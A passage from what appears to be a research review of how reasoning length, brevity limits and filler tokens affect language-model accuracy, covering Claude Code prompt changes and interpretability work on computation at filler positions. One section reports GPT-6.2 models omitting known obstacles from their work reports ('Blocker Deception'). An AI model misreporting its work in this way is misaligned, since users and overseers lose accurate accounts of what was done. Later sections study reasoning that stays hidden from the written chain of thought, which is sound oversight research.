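| Change if stopped after two | −13.7 points | −4.5 points |

In half of the chains, the answer had settled within the first 36% of the reasoning. Min and colleagues found broadly similar results in other models. In chains that ended in a wrong answer, 59% of the reasoning similarly came after that answer had settled, so any checking it contained did not change the answer.

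A reader would see much less of this surplus. Lorup also searched the reasoning for explicit statements like "the answer is" and marked the first one that no later statement contradicted. Depending on the model and problem set, only 30% to 61% of chains contained such a statement before the end, and only 5% to 11% of reasoning tokens came after it. Forced answers matched the final answer 93% to 100% of the time when taken after this statement, compared with 65% to 86% before it. The model could usually have given its final answer long before it stated it as a conclusion.

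The surplus can be identified only after the reasoning ends, when it is clear that the answer had settled. A rule that stops as soon as three forced answers agree can therefore stop too early. On the hard problems that rule lost 9.2 points, so further reasoning must have turned at least 117 wrong answers into right ones. Checking can be worthwhile even if it confirms the answer in most chains and catches an error in only a few. Some of those early answers may have been guesses the model made because the program interrupted it, in which case the later text finished the solution rather than correcting it. That would also help explain why corrections are so much rarer in *First Try Matters*, which counts only changes to an answer the model had already written down.

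Lorup then trained the model to write less. In two rounds, he sampled four solutions to each training problem, kept the two shortest correct ones and trained the model mostly on those. On 8,983 new problems, the resulting model, Concise-9B, used 34% fewer tokens and got 82.0% right, compared with 82.2% before. On the problems with forced answers, reasoning after the answer had settled fell by 51%, and reasoning before it fell by 12%. The cut in later reasoning made up 86% of the saving.

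Those results used a limit of 32,000 reasoning tokens, which cut off the original model more often than the concise one. When both could continue to 80,000 tokens, Concise-9B solved 25 fewer of the 1,276 hard problems than the original (95% interval 1 to 49). Fifteen of the 25 were among the 279 competition problems. Training can therefore remove much of the reasoning that comes after an answer with little loss of accuracy, but some of what it removes would have led to a solution on the longest problems. Lorup did not sort the removed text into doubts, checks and repetition, so we cannot tell how much of the loss came from missing doubt.

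### What doubt tells the reader

Even a "wait" that changes nothing could be useful if it shows a reader where to look for mistakes. Kou and colleagues found that OLMo-3 writes "wait" more often after an error, but also often when there is none. They gave the model the beginning of a solution, either correct or with one arithmetic error added. After reinforcement learning, it wrote "wait" within two sentences in 73.7% of the cases with an error and 25.4% of those without. Before this training, the figures were 47.1% and 19.9%.

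How much a reader can infer depends on how common errors are. If 5% of steps contain one, the probability of an error given a "wait" is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.737}{0.05 \times 0.737 + 0.95 \times 0.254} \approx 0.13.$$

An error is nearly three times as likely when the word appears, but if the word were treated as a warning, about seven out of eight warnings would be false. The trained model wrote, for example, "Wait, 2 is 2/1.", which restates a value that was already correct. These figures come from added arithmetic mistakes, which may be easier to notice than a flawed approach to a problem.

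Expressions of doubt may be better evidence about a whole response than about a particular step. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS from their internal activity during reasoning. Backtracking and sudden realizations occurred almost exclusively in responses where this prediction shifted strongly, which suggests they reflect real uncertainty and are not just a learned style. But the results were inconsistent on whether these expressions appeared at the same time as the shifts. Hwang and colleagues found a similar pattern at the level of whole solutions. At the start of a paragraph, the distilled DeepSeek model gave "Wait" an average probability of 25.8% in solutions with wrong final answers and 15.4% in those with correct ones. Hard problems probably produce both more doubt and more mistakes.

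The absence of doubt is harder to interpret. Kou and colleagues taught a small Qwen model to write "wait" about 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens, then trained it with reinforcement learning. Afterward, the word did not appear in a sample of three million tokens, and accuracy on MATH-500 had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. The model still got more than a fifth of the problems wrong without writing "wait" on any of them.

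## What happens when hidden reasoning is kept and only the answer is shortened?

If a model does hidden reasoning before it answers, limiting the length of the visible answer should not reduce its computation, because it can still work through the problem at full length and then report the result in a few words. If accuracy still falls, something other than lost computation must explain it, and a missing caveat is the obvious candidate. Reasoning models therefore offer the cleanest comparison between the two explanations, provided the limit doesn't affect the hidden reasoning.

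### Four combinations of reasoning and answer

A full test would vary the two lengths independently.

| Hidden reasoning | Visible answer | If brevity removes computation | If brevity removes caveats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Long | Best score | Best score |
| Long | Short | Still the best score | Lower, where the test rewards caveats |
| Short | Long | Some loss, unless the answer contains the working | Still the best score |
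| Short | Short | Worst score on problems with many steps | Lower, by the same amount as with long reasoning |

Let S(r, a) be the score with hidden reasoning of length r and a visible answer of length a. Shortening the answer then has two possible costs, one with the hidden reasoning kept and one with it cut:

$$D_{\text{kept}} = S(\text{long}, \text{long}) - S(\text{long}, \text{short}), \qquad D_{\text{cut}} = S(\text{short}, \text{long}) - S(\text{short}, \text{short}).$$

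If short answers fail for lack of computation, D_kept should be about zero and D_cut should be positive on problems with many steps, because the model has to work through the problem in visible text only when it lacks enough hidden reasoning. If they fail for lack of caveats, D_kept and D_cut should be about equal, and both should be zero under a grader that only checks the final answer against a key.

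In practice, it is hard to shorten only the answer, because an instruction to be brief may shorten the hidden reasoning too. An experimenter has to count the hidden tokens to find out. Extra text in the answer gives the model more room to compute the result only if it comes before the result.

### GPT-5 on a mathematics exam

Pyeon, Heo and colleagues (2025) came closest to a complete version of this design in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam*. They transcribed all 46 mathematics questions from the CSAT, South Korea's university entrance exam, within two hours of the exam's release, so no model could have seen them in training. They then ran GPT-5 at four levels of reasoning effort and three levels of verbosity, for twelve combinations.

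Raising the reasoning effort from minimal to high lifted the score from 82.6 to 100, while raising the verbosity barely changed it. Pyeon and colleagues describe the score as weighted by the points for each question, but no whole number of points out of the exam's 152 gives 82.6%, and 38 correct answers out of 46 does. So the extra reasoning probably added eight correct answers. Each question is worth 2.2 points on this scale, and a verbosity effect of one or two questions could easily have gone unnoticed.

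Accuracy did not fall when reasoning was plentiful, as both the lost-computation and dropped-caveat explanations predict. Dropped caveats would not affect accuracy because a program read only the final boxed answer. The gain from greater reasoning effort is more informative because dropped caveats cannot explain it.

At minimal effort, however, a longer answer should have helped if the model had used the extra text to work through the problem. It may not have helped because the prompt told the model to show its work and put the answer on the last line, so even the low-verbosity replies probably included some working before the answer. We also can't tell how much the verbosity setting shortened the replies, because the paper's token counts seem inconsistent with its reported cost. The paper gives roughly 60 tokens per problem at minimal effort and 240 to 268 at high effort, but a standard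 GPT-5 run cost $1.74 for the whole exam at $10 per million output tokens, which works out to more than 3,000 tokens per question.

*Ministral 3* (2026), a report on a family of small models from the French company Mistral, describes the effect of longer answers in chat models that have no hidden reasoning. The developers added long chains of thought to the models' training data, and performance on science and mathematics benchmarks rose as the share of this data increased. The models also began to reflect excessively, write internal monologues and backtrack in their answers, which the developers considered unnatural for a chat model. Visible text can apparently serve the same purpose as hidden reasoning if it contains working, although the models may have learned more from the new data than how to write at length.

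*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* compares three models to try to separate the effect of wordiness from the effect of reasoning. The first writes about 30 tokens per reply, the second writes about 60, and the third writes out its reasoning. The first two use no chain of thought, so the gap between them measures the effect of wordiness. The paper treats the gap between the second and third as the effect of reasoning with verbosity controlled, but their replies are not close in length. At the 4-billion-parameter size, the reasoning model's replies were about twenty times as long as the second model's.

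### Turning reasoning on while the answer stays the same length

Adding hidden reasoning can also change the visible answer, and someone comparing results carelessly would then attribute effects of the answer's length to the reasoning. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, measured this in five Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. These models have a switch that turns reasoning on or off without changing the model or the user's request. The test was IFEval, which has 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as "no commas". The program checked only the final answer.

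Turning reasoning on lowered the share of fully correct answers by only 0.55 to 3.52 percentage points, but between 10% and 20% of prompts switched from pass to fail or the reverse. Reasoning helped with requirements that involve counting or coordination across the whole answer, such as a word count or a minimum frequency for a letter, which Senthil Kumar calls "Planning". It hurt on requirements for exact form, such as all capitals or a fixed closing phrase, which the paper calls "Precision".

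Reasoning was bound to lower Qwen3's Precision scores, because Senthil Kumar formed that group from the requirements on which reasoning consistently did harm. A fairer check applied the same groups to four Hunyuan models from Tencent. Reasoning raised their Planning scores by 10.6 to 20.1 points and lowered their Precision scores by 5.3 to 9.6 points.

A longer answer has more chances to contain an error. If each word had a 0.1% chance of introducing a stray comma, a 170-word answer would avoid commas with probability 0.999¹⁷⁰, or about 84%, and a 340-word answer with probability of about 71%. Senthil Kumar therefore compared pairs of answers of similar length, one with reasoning and one without.

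| Pairs compared | Share of pairs | Planning | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | +5.3 points | −8.5 points |
| Lengths within 30% | 58% | +4.5 | −1.6 |
| Lengths within 20% | 43% | +3.6 | −1.8 |
| Lengths within 10% | 24% | +4.7 | −2.3 |

Matching the lengths shrank the Precision penalty from 8.5 points to about 2. Longer answers therefore appear to have caused most of the harm, and the reasoning itself little, although the typical answer hardly changed in length. In the four larger models, the median moved by fewer than ten words, while the mean rose by 11 to 34 words because a few answers became much longer.

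Matching can also remove failures that length did not cause. The Precision group includes requests to repeat the user's prompt word for word and to give two separate responses. A model that omits the repetition or the second response writes a shorter answer. Matching then discards the pair because the lengths differ, even though the failure caused that difference. Length may therefore explain less of the penalty than the table suggests. Senthil Kumar presents the matched figures as a robustness check, not a causal estimate.

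The Planning gains matter more for the lost-computation explanation because they remain when the visible answers are about the same length. A model still does better at counting and coordinating if it can reason first.

Another experiment by Senthil Kumar tested where the gains arise, using requirements that one of the four smaller models passed with reasoning on and failed with it off, or the reverse. The experiment copied some of the model's internal activity from processing the prompt in the successful run into the failing run, before the model wrote any text. At least one copy made the model pass in 52% of the 156 Precision failures but only 31% of the 59 Planning failures. The copy cannot include anything the model would have worked out while writing its reasoning, so the lower figure fits the idea that much of the Planning benefit comes from the written reasoning. However, the comparison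 is not symmetrical, because the Planning failures happened with reasoning off and the Precision failures with it on.

The content of the reasoning doesn't clarify the mechanism. Whether the reasoning discussed the relevant requirement was almost uncorrelated with success on Planning requirements (a correlation of about 0.02). In the 39 cases where reasoning turned a Planning success into a failure, it was on average more relevant to the requirement than in the cases where it helped. A model can apparently work out what an answer needs and still write one that lacks it.

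### Reasoning models and false premises

Mathematics and formatting tests don't cover the case that matters most for caveats, in which a model reasons at length and must then reject a false premise in a short answer. Le Jeune and colleagues tested no reasoning models in the first Phare study. Giskard's second version of Phare, released in December 2025, added several, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek R1.

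The release post, *Phare LLM benchmark V2*, does not compare concise and neutral prompts, so the second version does not show whether hidden reasoning protects a model from the effect of a brevity instruction. The post describes the methodology as the same as in the first version, so concise prompts may still be part of the test, with their results averaged into the overall scores. Giskard's methodology page lists about 8,800 hallucination samples and does not mention conciseness.

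It does report how reasoning models handle false claims in general. They were better than other models at debunking claims that the user presented explicitly, but had no statistical advantage when the falsehood was built into a leading question. One possible reason is that the model reasons about what the user asks, so a question about which country will send the troops directs its reasoning at choosing a country instead of checking whether the underlying claim is true.

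This is weak evidence against the lost-computation explanation. If models accept false premises because they lack room to reason, reasoning models should do better on these questions. But the post compares models that differ in training as well as in reasoning, and finding no significant advantage does not show that none exists. Running the same model with reasoning on and off, as Senthil Kumar did, would be a better test.

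Reasoning seems to help with some factual tasks. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) reports that more of GPT-5.5's references can be verified when its reasoning effort is higher. An invented reference is as long as a real one, so a lack of room in the answer probably doesn't explain the difference. With more reasoning, the model may recall better references or discard doubtful ones.

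### Three changes to Claude Code

The best-known case of a length limit causing trouble in a product involves Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. It works as an agent, reading files, editing them and running commands through a series of tool calls, with hidden reasoning and short visible messages between calls. In the spring of 2026, users complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes.

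| Change | In effect | What it removed | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Some of the hidden reasoning | Slightly worse internal test results; users found it less intelligent |
| Bug that kept deleting older reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Reasoning the model had already written | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
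| Word limits on visible text | April 16 to April 20 | Visible messages | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

A line in the system prompt limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail". Anthropic had added it because its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, was unusually wordy. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no problem. When the company later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed the 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

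Lower effort is the easiest of the three to interpret. The model did less hidden reasoning and, according to Anthropic, the results were slightly worse, as we would expect if the lost-computation explanation is right. Anthropic says in the same post that output generally improves the longer the model thinks.

The bug is more revealing because it removed reasoning the model had already done. Anthropic had meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. Instead, the program cleared it on every later turn and kept only the most recent block. The model could still reason about its next step, but it could no longer read why it had made its earlier edits. Keeping hidden reasoning at full length therefore protects an agent only if the reasoning stays in the text the model reads on later turns.

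That gives a reason why the 25-word limit might do harm even though it applies only to visible text. A message between two tool calls comes before everything the agent does next, and the model reads it again in each later forward pass, unlike text that follows an answer. For example, a note that the date parser fails only on leap years and that the cache is fine saves the model from having to reach that conclusion again. That note fits within 25 words, but a list of eight files still to check, with the reason for each, does not. Such messages are both visible output and working memory, so an agent's work doesn't fit the two-by-two design, which requires a clean division between hidden reasoning and a final answer.

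One counterargument is that a visible note may only duplicate what the model can already read, because Claude Code normally keeps the hidden reasoning in the conversation history as well. Anthropic had fixed the deletion bug six days before it introduced the word limits. On this view, the limits should have had little effect, which is consistent with a drop of only 3%.

The instruction may also have worked in other ways. It could have shortened the hidden reasoning, though Anthropic does not report measuring its length. It could have led the model to treat each job as smaller and run fewer checks. The 100-word limit may also have led the model to leave warnings out of the final response, but that would lower a score only if the grader read the response, and Anthropic does not describe the grading.

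The drop is uncertain too. Anthropic does not give the number of tasks, the margin of error, or whether 3% means percentage points. On a test of 500 tasks with a success rate of 70%, two independent runs would often differ by three points through chance alone, and running many evaluations makes it more likely that at least one will dip by chance. A similar result for two models makes chance a less likely explanation. But Anthropic also writes that the line hurt performance "in combination with other prompt changes", and both word limits were in that line, so nobody outside the company can tell which limit or change mattered.

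The case therefore suggests that cutting visible text can hurt a model's performance even when its hidden reasoning is kept, but it doesn't show how. Testing the 25-word and 100-word limits separately would help identify the cause. If the missing text had served as working memory, the 25-word limit should cause nearly all of the harm, and the harm should grow with the number of tool calls in a task.

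### Obstacles missing from the report

An agent can also do its work with its reasoning intact and then leave something important out of its report. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that the two new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's summary, which calls these "known obstacles". If the models did know of the obstacles, these omissions are clear cases of dropped caveats, since mentioning the obstacles would have told the user that part of the job was not done.

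OpenAI has not shown that brevity caused this behaviour, although the same announcement says that both models achieve better results with fewer output tokens. The token count covers hidden reasoning as well as the report, and the new models differ from their predecessors in more than output length. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the behaviour under the heading "Blocker Deception", which presents it as a matter of honesty rather than length. Saying that a file was missing would also take only a few words.

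OpenAI found that adding instructions to Codex, its programming agent, substantially reduced the omissions. That suggests the models could often have reported the obstacle but did not, whatever the reason. Testing whether brevity contributes to the omissions would require giving the same model the same blocked task, asking for reports of different lengths, and checking that its hidden reasoning mentioned the obstacle each time.

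## Can a model compute over tokens that carry no meaning?

Cutting the text before an answer removes both the words and the positions they occupied in the network. Filler tokens, such as a row of dots or a count from 1 to 300, restore the positions without the words. If a model answers better after a row of dots, some of the benefit of writing text does not depend on the text's meaning.

### More positions, but no more layers

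A transformer runs all its layers at every position, whatever token is there. When dots separate a question from its answer, attention lets each dot use information from the question and earlier dots, and the position that produces the answer can use the results. For example, answering "What is the atomic number of iridium plus the atomic number of bromine?" requires finding 77 and 35 and adding them. With dots, the model can look up each number at a different dot and leave only the addition for the end, instead of doing all the work in the few positions between the end of the question and the answer.

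Adding dots lets the network do more computation in parallel, but not more steps in sequence. A dot is the same whatever the network has computed, so it cannot carry a result back to the first layer. With L layers, n tokens in the question and m dots, the network runs a layer L(n + m) times, but no result can depend on more than L layers in sequence. If the model instead writes out t tokens of working, that sequence can grow to about L(t + 1) layers.

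In the five-object problem, dots would therefore give a model more places to merge pairs of instructions. But they would not add rounds of merging, and 1,024 instructions still need ten rounds.

*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that transformers of fixed depth, given a polynomial number of blank tokens, can solve exactly the problems in TC0, the class that constant-depth circuits with majority gates can solve. Theorists already knew that blank tokens could not take a transformer beyond TC0, because they make the equivalent circuit wider but no deeper. The paper adds that they are enough to reach all of it. To check a statement about k positions in the input, the construction uses n^k blank tokens, one for each way of choosing the positions, and tests every choice in parallel. For three positions in an input of 100 tokens, that takes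 a million blanks, so we can't infer from the theorem what a model can do with 300 dots.

Blank tokens can also help with problems that small networks otherwise fail to learn. In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, London and Kanade (2025) trained two-layer transformers to decide parity, which trained transformers usually get wrong on long strings unless they write out intermediate steps. The models learned parity with pause tokens and appeared unable to learn it without them.

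### Early models and special training

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, tried to explain why tests in 2023 had found no benefit from filler in Claude 2 and GPT-3.5. (GPT-4 gained about ten points on school word problems but showed no clear gain on three other mathematical tasks.) They trained a small four-layer transformer from scratch on a problem that suits parallel computation. The task was to determine whether any three strings in a list of short digit strings add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. For example, 75, 22 and 13 qualify, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both end in zero.

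A list of 12 strings contains 220 possible triples. Without filler, the model got 66% right on lists of that length, close to chance, even with five times as much training. With dots, it got 100%. At each dot, the model could add one pair of strings in one layer and look for a matching third string in the next. At the answer position, it would then only need to check whether there was a match at any dot.

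The model learned to use the filler dots only when half of its training examples included the written-out sums of all the pairs. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on dots alone, using lists of 14 strings, its accuracy was about 71%, no better than without filler. Training on written solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones did not help either. Because most written human reasoning works that way, Pfau and colleagues thought existing language models were unlikely to have learned to use filler from ordinary text.

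### Recent models gain without special training

Later models benefited anyway, a finding that *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) credits to Ryan Greenblatt. In December 2025, Greenblatt tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 mostly easy competition problems. It got 45% right when it had to answer immediately, and 51% right when a count from 1 to 300 came between the problem and the answer. Chance would almost never produce a difference this large (p = 4 × 10⁻⁷).

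The wording of the prompt could also have caused this gain. It described the filler as extra space to process the problem, which might have changed how the model approached the task. Greenblatt tried other descriptions of the filler, and they made practically no difference. The type of filler hardly mattered for Opus 4.5 either. Dots gave 50%, and 300 words of lorem ipsum placeholder text gave 51%.

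Repeating the problem several times also raised the score to 51%. The extra copies have meaning but add no new information. They may help because attention covers only earlier text, so every word in the second copy can draw on the whole problem, including the parts that came later in the first copy. Weaker models generally gained more from repetition than from counting.

Greenblatt could not tell whether filler had helped with anything besides arithmetic. His follow-up, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, used questions that require the model to recall one fact to look up the next. Filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% on two-step questions and from 18% to 34% on three-step ones. Claude Opus 4's rose from 17% to 31% and from 5% to 7%. The Gemini figures are less certain because Greenblatt had to work around the lack of a setting to turn the model's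 reasoning off. The gains don't conflict with the theory, because two or three dependent steps can fit within a model's layers.

Some smaller models also benefit from filler. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 points on multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge when spaces, full stops or similar characters come before the answer. That is the best result from many combinations of model, character and quantity, so it overstates the typical gain. These questions tend to need little calculation, and the filler may have changed how the models choose an answer letter.

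*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports mixed results across 13 models. Each model saw ten solved examples and then had to answer directly, with or without a count from 1 to 100. The arithmetic problems had five to seven nested operations. The table shows results for six of the models.

| Model | Nested arithmetic | Four-digit multiplication |
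|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% → 14.1% | 77.0% → 82.7% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% → 99.9% | 98.5% → 100% |

GPT-5.5 could already solve almost all of these problems without filler. The largest gain in the study, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is probably misleading. Baherwani and colleagues could not force that model to answer directly, so they discarded every reply that contained visible reasoning. With counting filler, they discarded about 90% of its replies, and the remaining problems were probably easier than average.

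Filler can also lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to computation. Lists of animals or fruit cut Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication from 90.6% to zero because the model produced long outputs instead of using the short answer format.

### Does the gain come from extra computation?

If filler tokens such as dots let a model do more computation on a question, they should help only when they come after it, because the computation at each token cannot use later tokens. Baherwani and colleagues tested this on Opus 4.5 by repeating the word "pause" before or after the question. Multiplication scores rose by 8.9 points with the filler after the question and by 1.6 points with it before. Arithmetic scores rose by 6.7 points with the filler after the question and fell by 1.6 points with it before. Brauer and colleagues found no gain from filler placed before the question.

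Another experiment by Baherwani and colleagues suggests the opposite. Without solved examples in the prompt, adding a count as filler raised Qwen3-235B's multiplication score from 57.3% to 60.9%. When they blocked the filler positions from drawing on any earlier text, including the question, the score was still 60.7%, so work on the question at those positions cannot have produced the gain. They suggest that filler may also change how the model spreads its attention, or help by moving the answer to a later position. A higher score after filler is therefore not enough to show hidden computation, and researchers have to examine what the network stores at the filler positions.

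### What the network stores at the dots

Brauer and colleagues did this for two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They chose four tasks with a nameable intermediate result. For example, one question asks for the last letter of an Indian state's capital, and the intermediate result is the city.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a number to a recalled fact | 54% → 72% | – |
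| Add two atomic numbers | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Find a letter in a recalled name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a system of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

The equations used made-up variable names and random numbers, so the model could not answer from memory. A typical problem defines bec = 50 and cad = 2bec − 21 among several irrelevant variables, then asks for 2cad − 29. The model has to compute 100, 79, 158 and finally 129. Kimi K2 received an easier version, so its scores are not comparable with DeepSeek V3's. The table shows roughly the best result for each task, which favours filler, but on the equations every filler length tested gave a significant gain.

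Filler made of dots, counting or the alphabet helped about equally on the first task. Scores were about ten points lower when the numbers or letters were scrambled, so filler seems to work best when it is predictable.

The filler dots changed where the model's attention went. In DeepSeek V3 without filler, attention from the answer position to the question peaked at 15.8%, in layer 40. With filler, it fell to 3–4% in that layer, and 13–18% went to the filler instead. The filler positions attended to the question and to one another, so the answer position got much of its information about the question through the dots.

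Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to see what that information was. This technique converts the network's internal state at an intermediate layer into token probabilities, as if it were the final layer. When DeepSeek V3 added two atomic numbers correctly, the first number was clearest in the early filler positions and the second in later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, both atomic numbers were usually still present but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

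When the model solved the equations with filler, the intermediate values appeared in the same order through the layers as they did without filler, but at many token positions instead of one. When the model wrote out its working, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. This fits the theory that filler allows more parallel computation in a single pass but doesn't add sequential steps, although the comparison was made by eye on one task.

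Finding a value at a dot doesn't prove that the model uses it. To test this, Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. They replaced the stored activations at the first question's dots with those from the second. Stored activations are the information a transformer saves at each position for later positions to use. With 100 dots, the second question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's predictions for the first question, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

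The same procedure on the equations moved the other question's answer from 236th to 15th place. The model's reply changed in about 35% of cases but matched the other question's answer in only 6%, so transplants that changed the reply usually disrupted the calculation without replacing it. We would expect this if the answer position combined the information at the dots with information still available from the question.

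The effect also depends on which filler positions are transplanted. In the sums of atomic numbers with 50 dots, 12 of the 53 filler positions held the first number most clearly. Transplanting only those 12 produced 93% of the effect on the ranking that transplanting all 53 did. Transplanting the other 41 had little effect and never made the model switch to the other answer.

### Recovering the intermediate values

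In those experiments the researchers already knew which values to look for. They also built a method that finds the values without being told the question or the answer. For each question e, it gives every token t in the vocabulary a score,

$$s_e(t) = \sum_{\ell,\, i} \left[\, P_e(t \mid \ell, i) - \bar{P}(t \mid \ell, i) \,\right],$$

where P_e is the probability that the logit lens assigns to the token at layer ℓ and filler position i, and P̄ is the average of that probability over all questions. The subtraction removes tokens that score highly whatever the question is. A second language model then reads the 50 highest-scoring tokens and guesses which numbers or names the first model was working with.

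| Task and model | Value among the top two tokens | Value among Claude Sonnet 4.6's top two guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled fact, DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 94.3% |
| Two atomic numbers, DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 82.3% |
| Two atomic numbers, Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 90.0% |
| Recalled name, DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 92.7% |
| Recalled name, Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 90.2% |
| Equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% |

These figures cover only questions the model answered correctly, and a sum of atomic numbers counts as a success only if both numbers appear.

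Part of the judge's success may come from its own knowledge. If "Neptune" and "uranium" are on the list, it can guess that the number is 93, the atomic number of neptunium. When Brauer and colleagues kept only the numbers in DeepSeek V3's lists, Sonnet's success rate fell from 82.3% to 36.4%. When they kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, the rate fell to 39.2%. They conclude that the judge selects values already on the list rather than generating them. But 39.2% is slightly higher than the rate without a judge, so Sonnet must sometimes have worked out the numbers from the names of the elements.

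The equations are the cleanest evidence because their made-up variables give the judge no such clues. The value was among the top two tokens in 82.1% of cases, and the judge added almost nothing.

### Filler compared with written working

The lost-computation explanation predicts that filler can make up for part of what a model loses when it writes less, while the dropped-caveat explanation predicts no effect. The gains on arithmetic and equations favour the first, since a row of dots cannot restore a missing caveat and would earn no credit if it did. We can measure how much of the loss filler repairs by dividing its gain by the gain from written working:

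$$\frac{A_{\text{filler}} - A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{working}} - A_{\text{none}}}.$$

On Greenblatt's competition problems, Opus 4.5 got 45% right without filler or reasoning, 51% with filler, and 90.6% when it could use up to 12,000 reasoning tokens. The gain from filler was therefore about 13% of the gain from reasoning. Adding more filler would not close the gap, because accuracy often fell when the filler became very long. Baherwani and colleagues also describe the gains from filler as small compared with those from an explicit chain of thought on the same problems.

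Pfau and colleagues found that filler recovered a much higher share of the gain from written working, about 91%, on a task in which a small model had to undo a shift applied to each number in a list and then count matching pairs. The model's best scores were 78.7% with neither filler nor written working, 93.6% with filler and 95.1% with written working. But they had designed the task so that the model could treat each number separately, and had trained the model on both written working and filler. Competition problems usually contain steps that depend on each other, and Opus 4.5 had no known training in using filler. On such problems, most of the benefit of written working seems to come from its content.

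### Could a caveat work as filler?

A caveat before the answer occupies positions in the network, just as dots do. A model could in principle work out the answer while writing "This is a difficult question, and sources disagree". Deleting that sentence could then lower accuracy, even though it states none of the reasoning.

A model writes its own caveats, while most of these experiments insert the filler for it, but this difference may not matter much. Brauer and colleagues gave Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, solved examples containing filler and told it not to reason in words. It wrote the filler correctly in 71% of attempts. In those cases, its accuracy on the equations was 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% with 25 counting tokens, compared with 28.7% without filler.

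A more important difference is that a caveat has to make sense, so the network has to choose each word. This may leave it less capacity for other work than it has when producing a row of dots. Pfau and colleagues expected text to work as filler only if producing it took little computation.

Nobody appears to have tested ordinary caveats as filler, and Baherwani and colleagues list natural reasoning text among the fillers they did not try. The closest experiment, in *Preliminary Explorations on Latent Side Task Uplift*, compared vague reasoning with repeated phrases of the same length as filler for Claude Opus 4.5, and found that the repeated phrases worked better. Vague reasoning that the model wrote itself did worst, even though the model could see the problem as it wrote.

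Baherwani and colleagues also tried to train a model to work on one question while writing about another. Qwen3-235B had to answer two questions in a single reply, and the rewards encouraged it to start on the second while it was still reasoning about the first. It never learned to do this and found other ways to earn the reward. In one version, the second answer was just as good when a single random token replaced the reasoning about the first question.

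A direct test would take replies in which a caveat precedes the answer, then either delete the caveat or replace each of its tokens with a dot. If accuracy fell only after deletion, the model needed the token positions but not the words. If accuracy fell equally in both cases, the caveat's meaning mattered. Neither result would matter much for most everyday questions, because models usually give the answer first, as Poddar and colleagues found.

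## How much reasoning fits between one readable token and the next?

When a model still answers correctly after losing part of its working, either the missing tokens were unnecessary or the network did their work internally. The filler-token experiments show that such internal work happens. Counting tokens can't distinguish the two cases, but the internal work has an upper limit, because a transformer can perform only so many operations in sequence before it has to write a token. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines this limit and calculates it for real models.

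### The longest path between readable points

Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the network as a circuit whose wires carry numbers. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number. For a network with weights θ and S parameters, the depth is

$$\mathrm{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \mathrm{Length}(P).$$

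C ranges over all circuits that compute the same function with a number of gates polynomial in S, and P ranges over the paths from input to output in a circuit. The depth is the length of the longest path in the shallowest such circuit. The size limit excludes giant lookup tables, which could make almost any computation look shallow.

We then mark which points in the computation people can read. In an ordinary language model, these are the tokens. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between one set of readable points and the next, so in a transformer the count restarts with every written token.

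The paper's small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit ends with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Part of the network | Operations in sequence | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply, ReLU | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply, add four numbers in two rounds, ReLU | 4 |
| Output | Multiply, add four numbers in two rounds | 3 |

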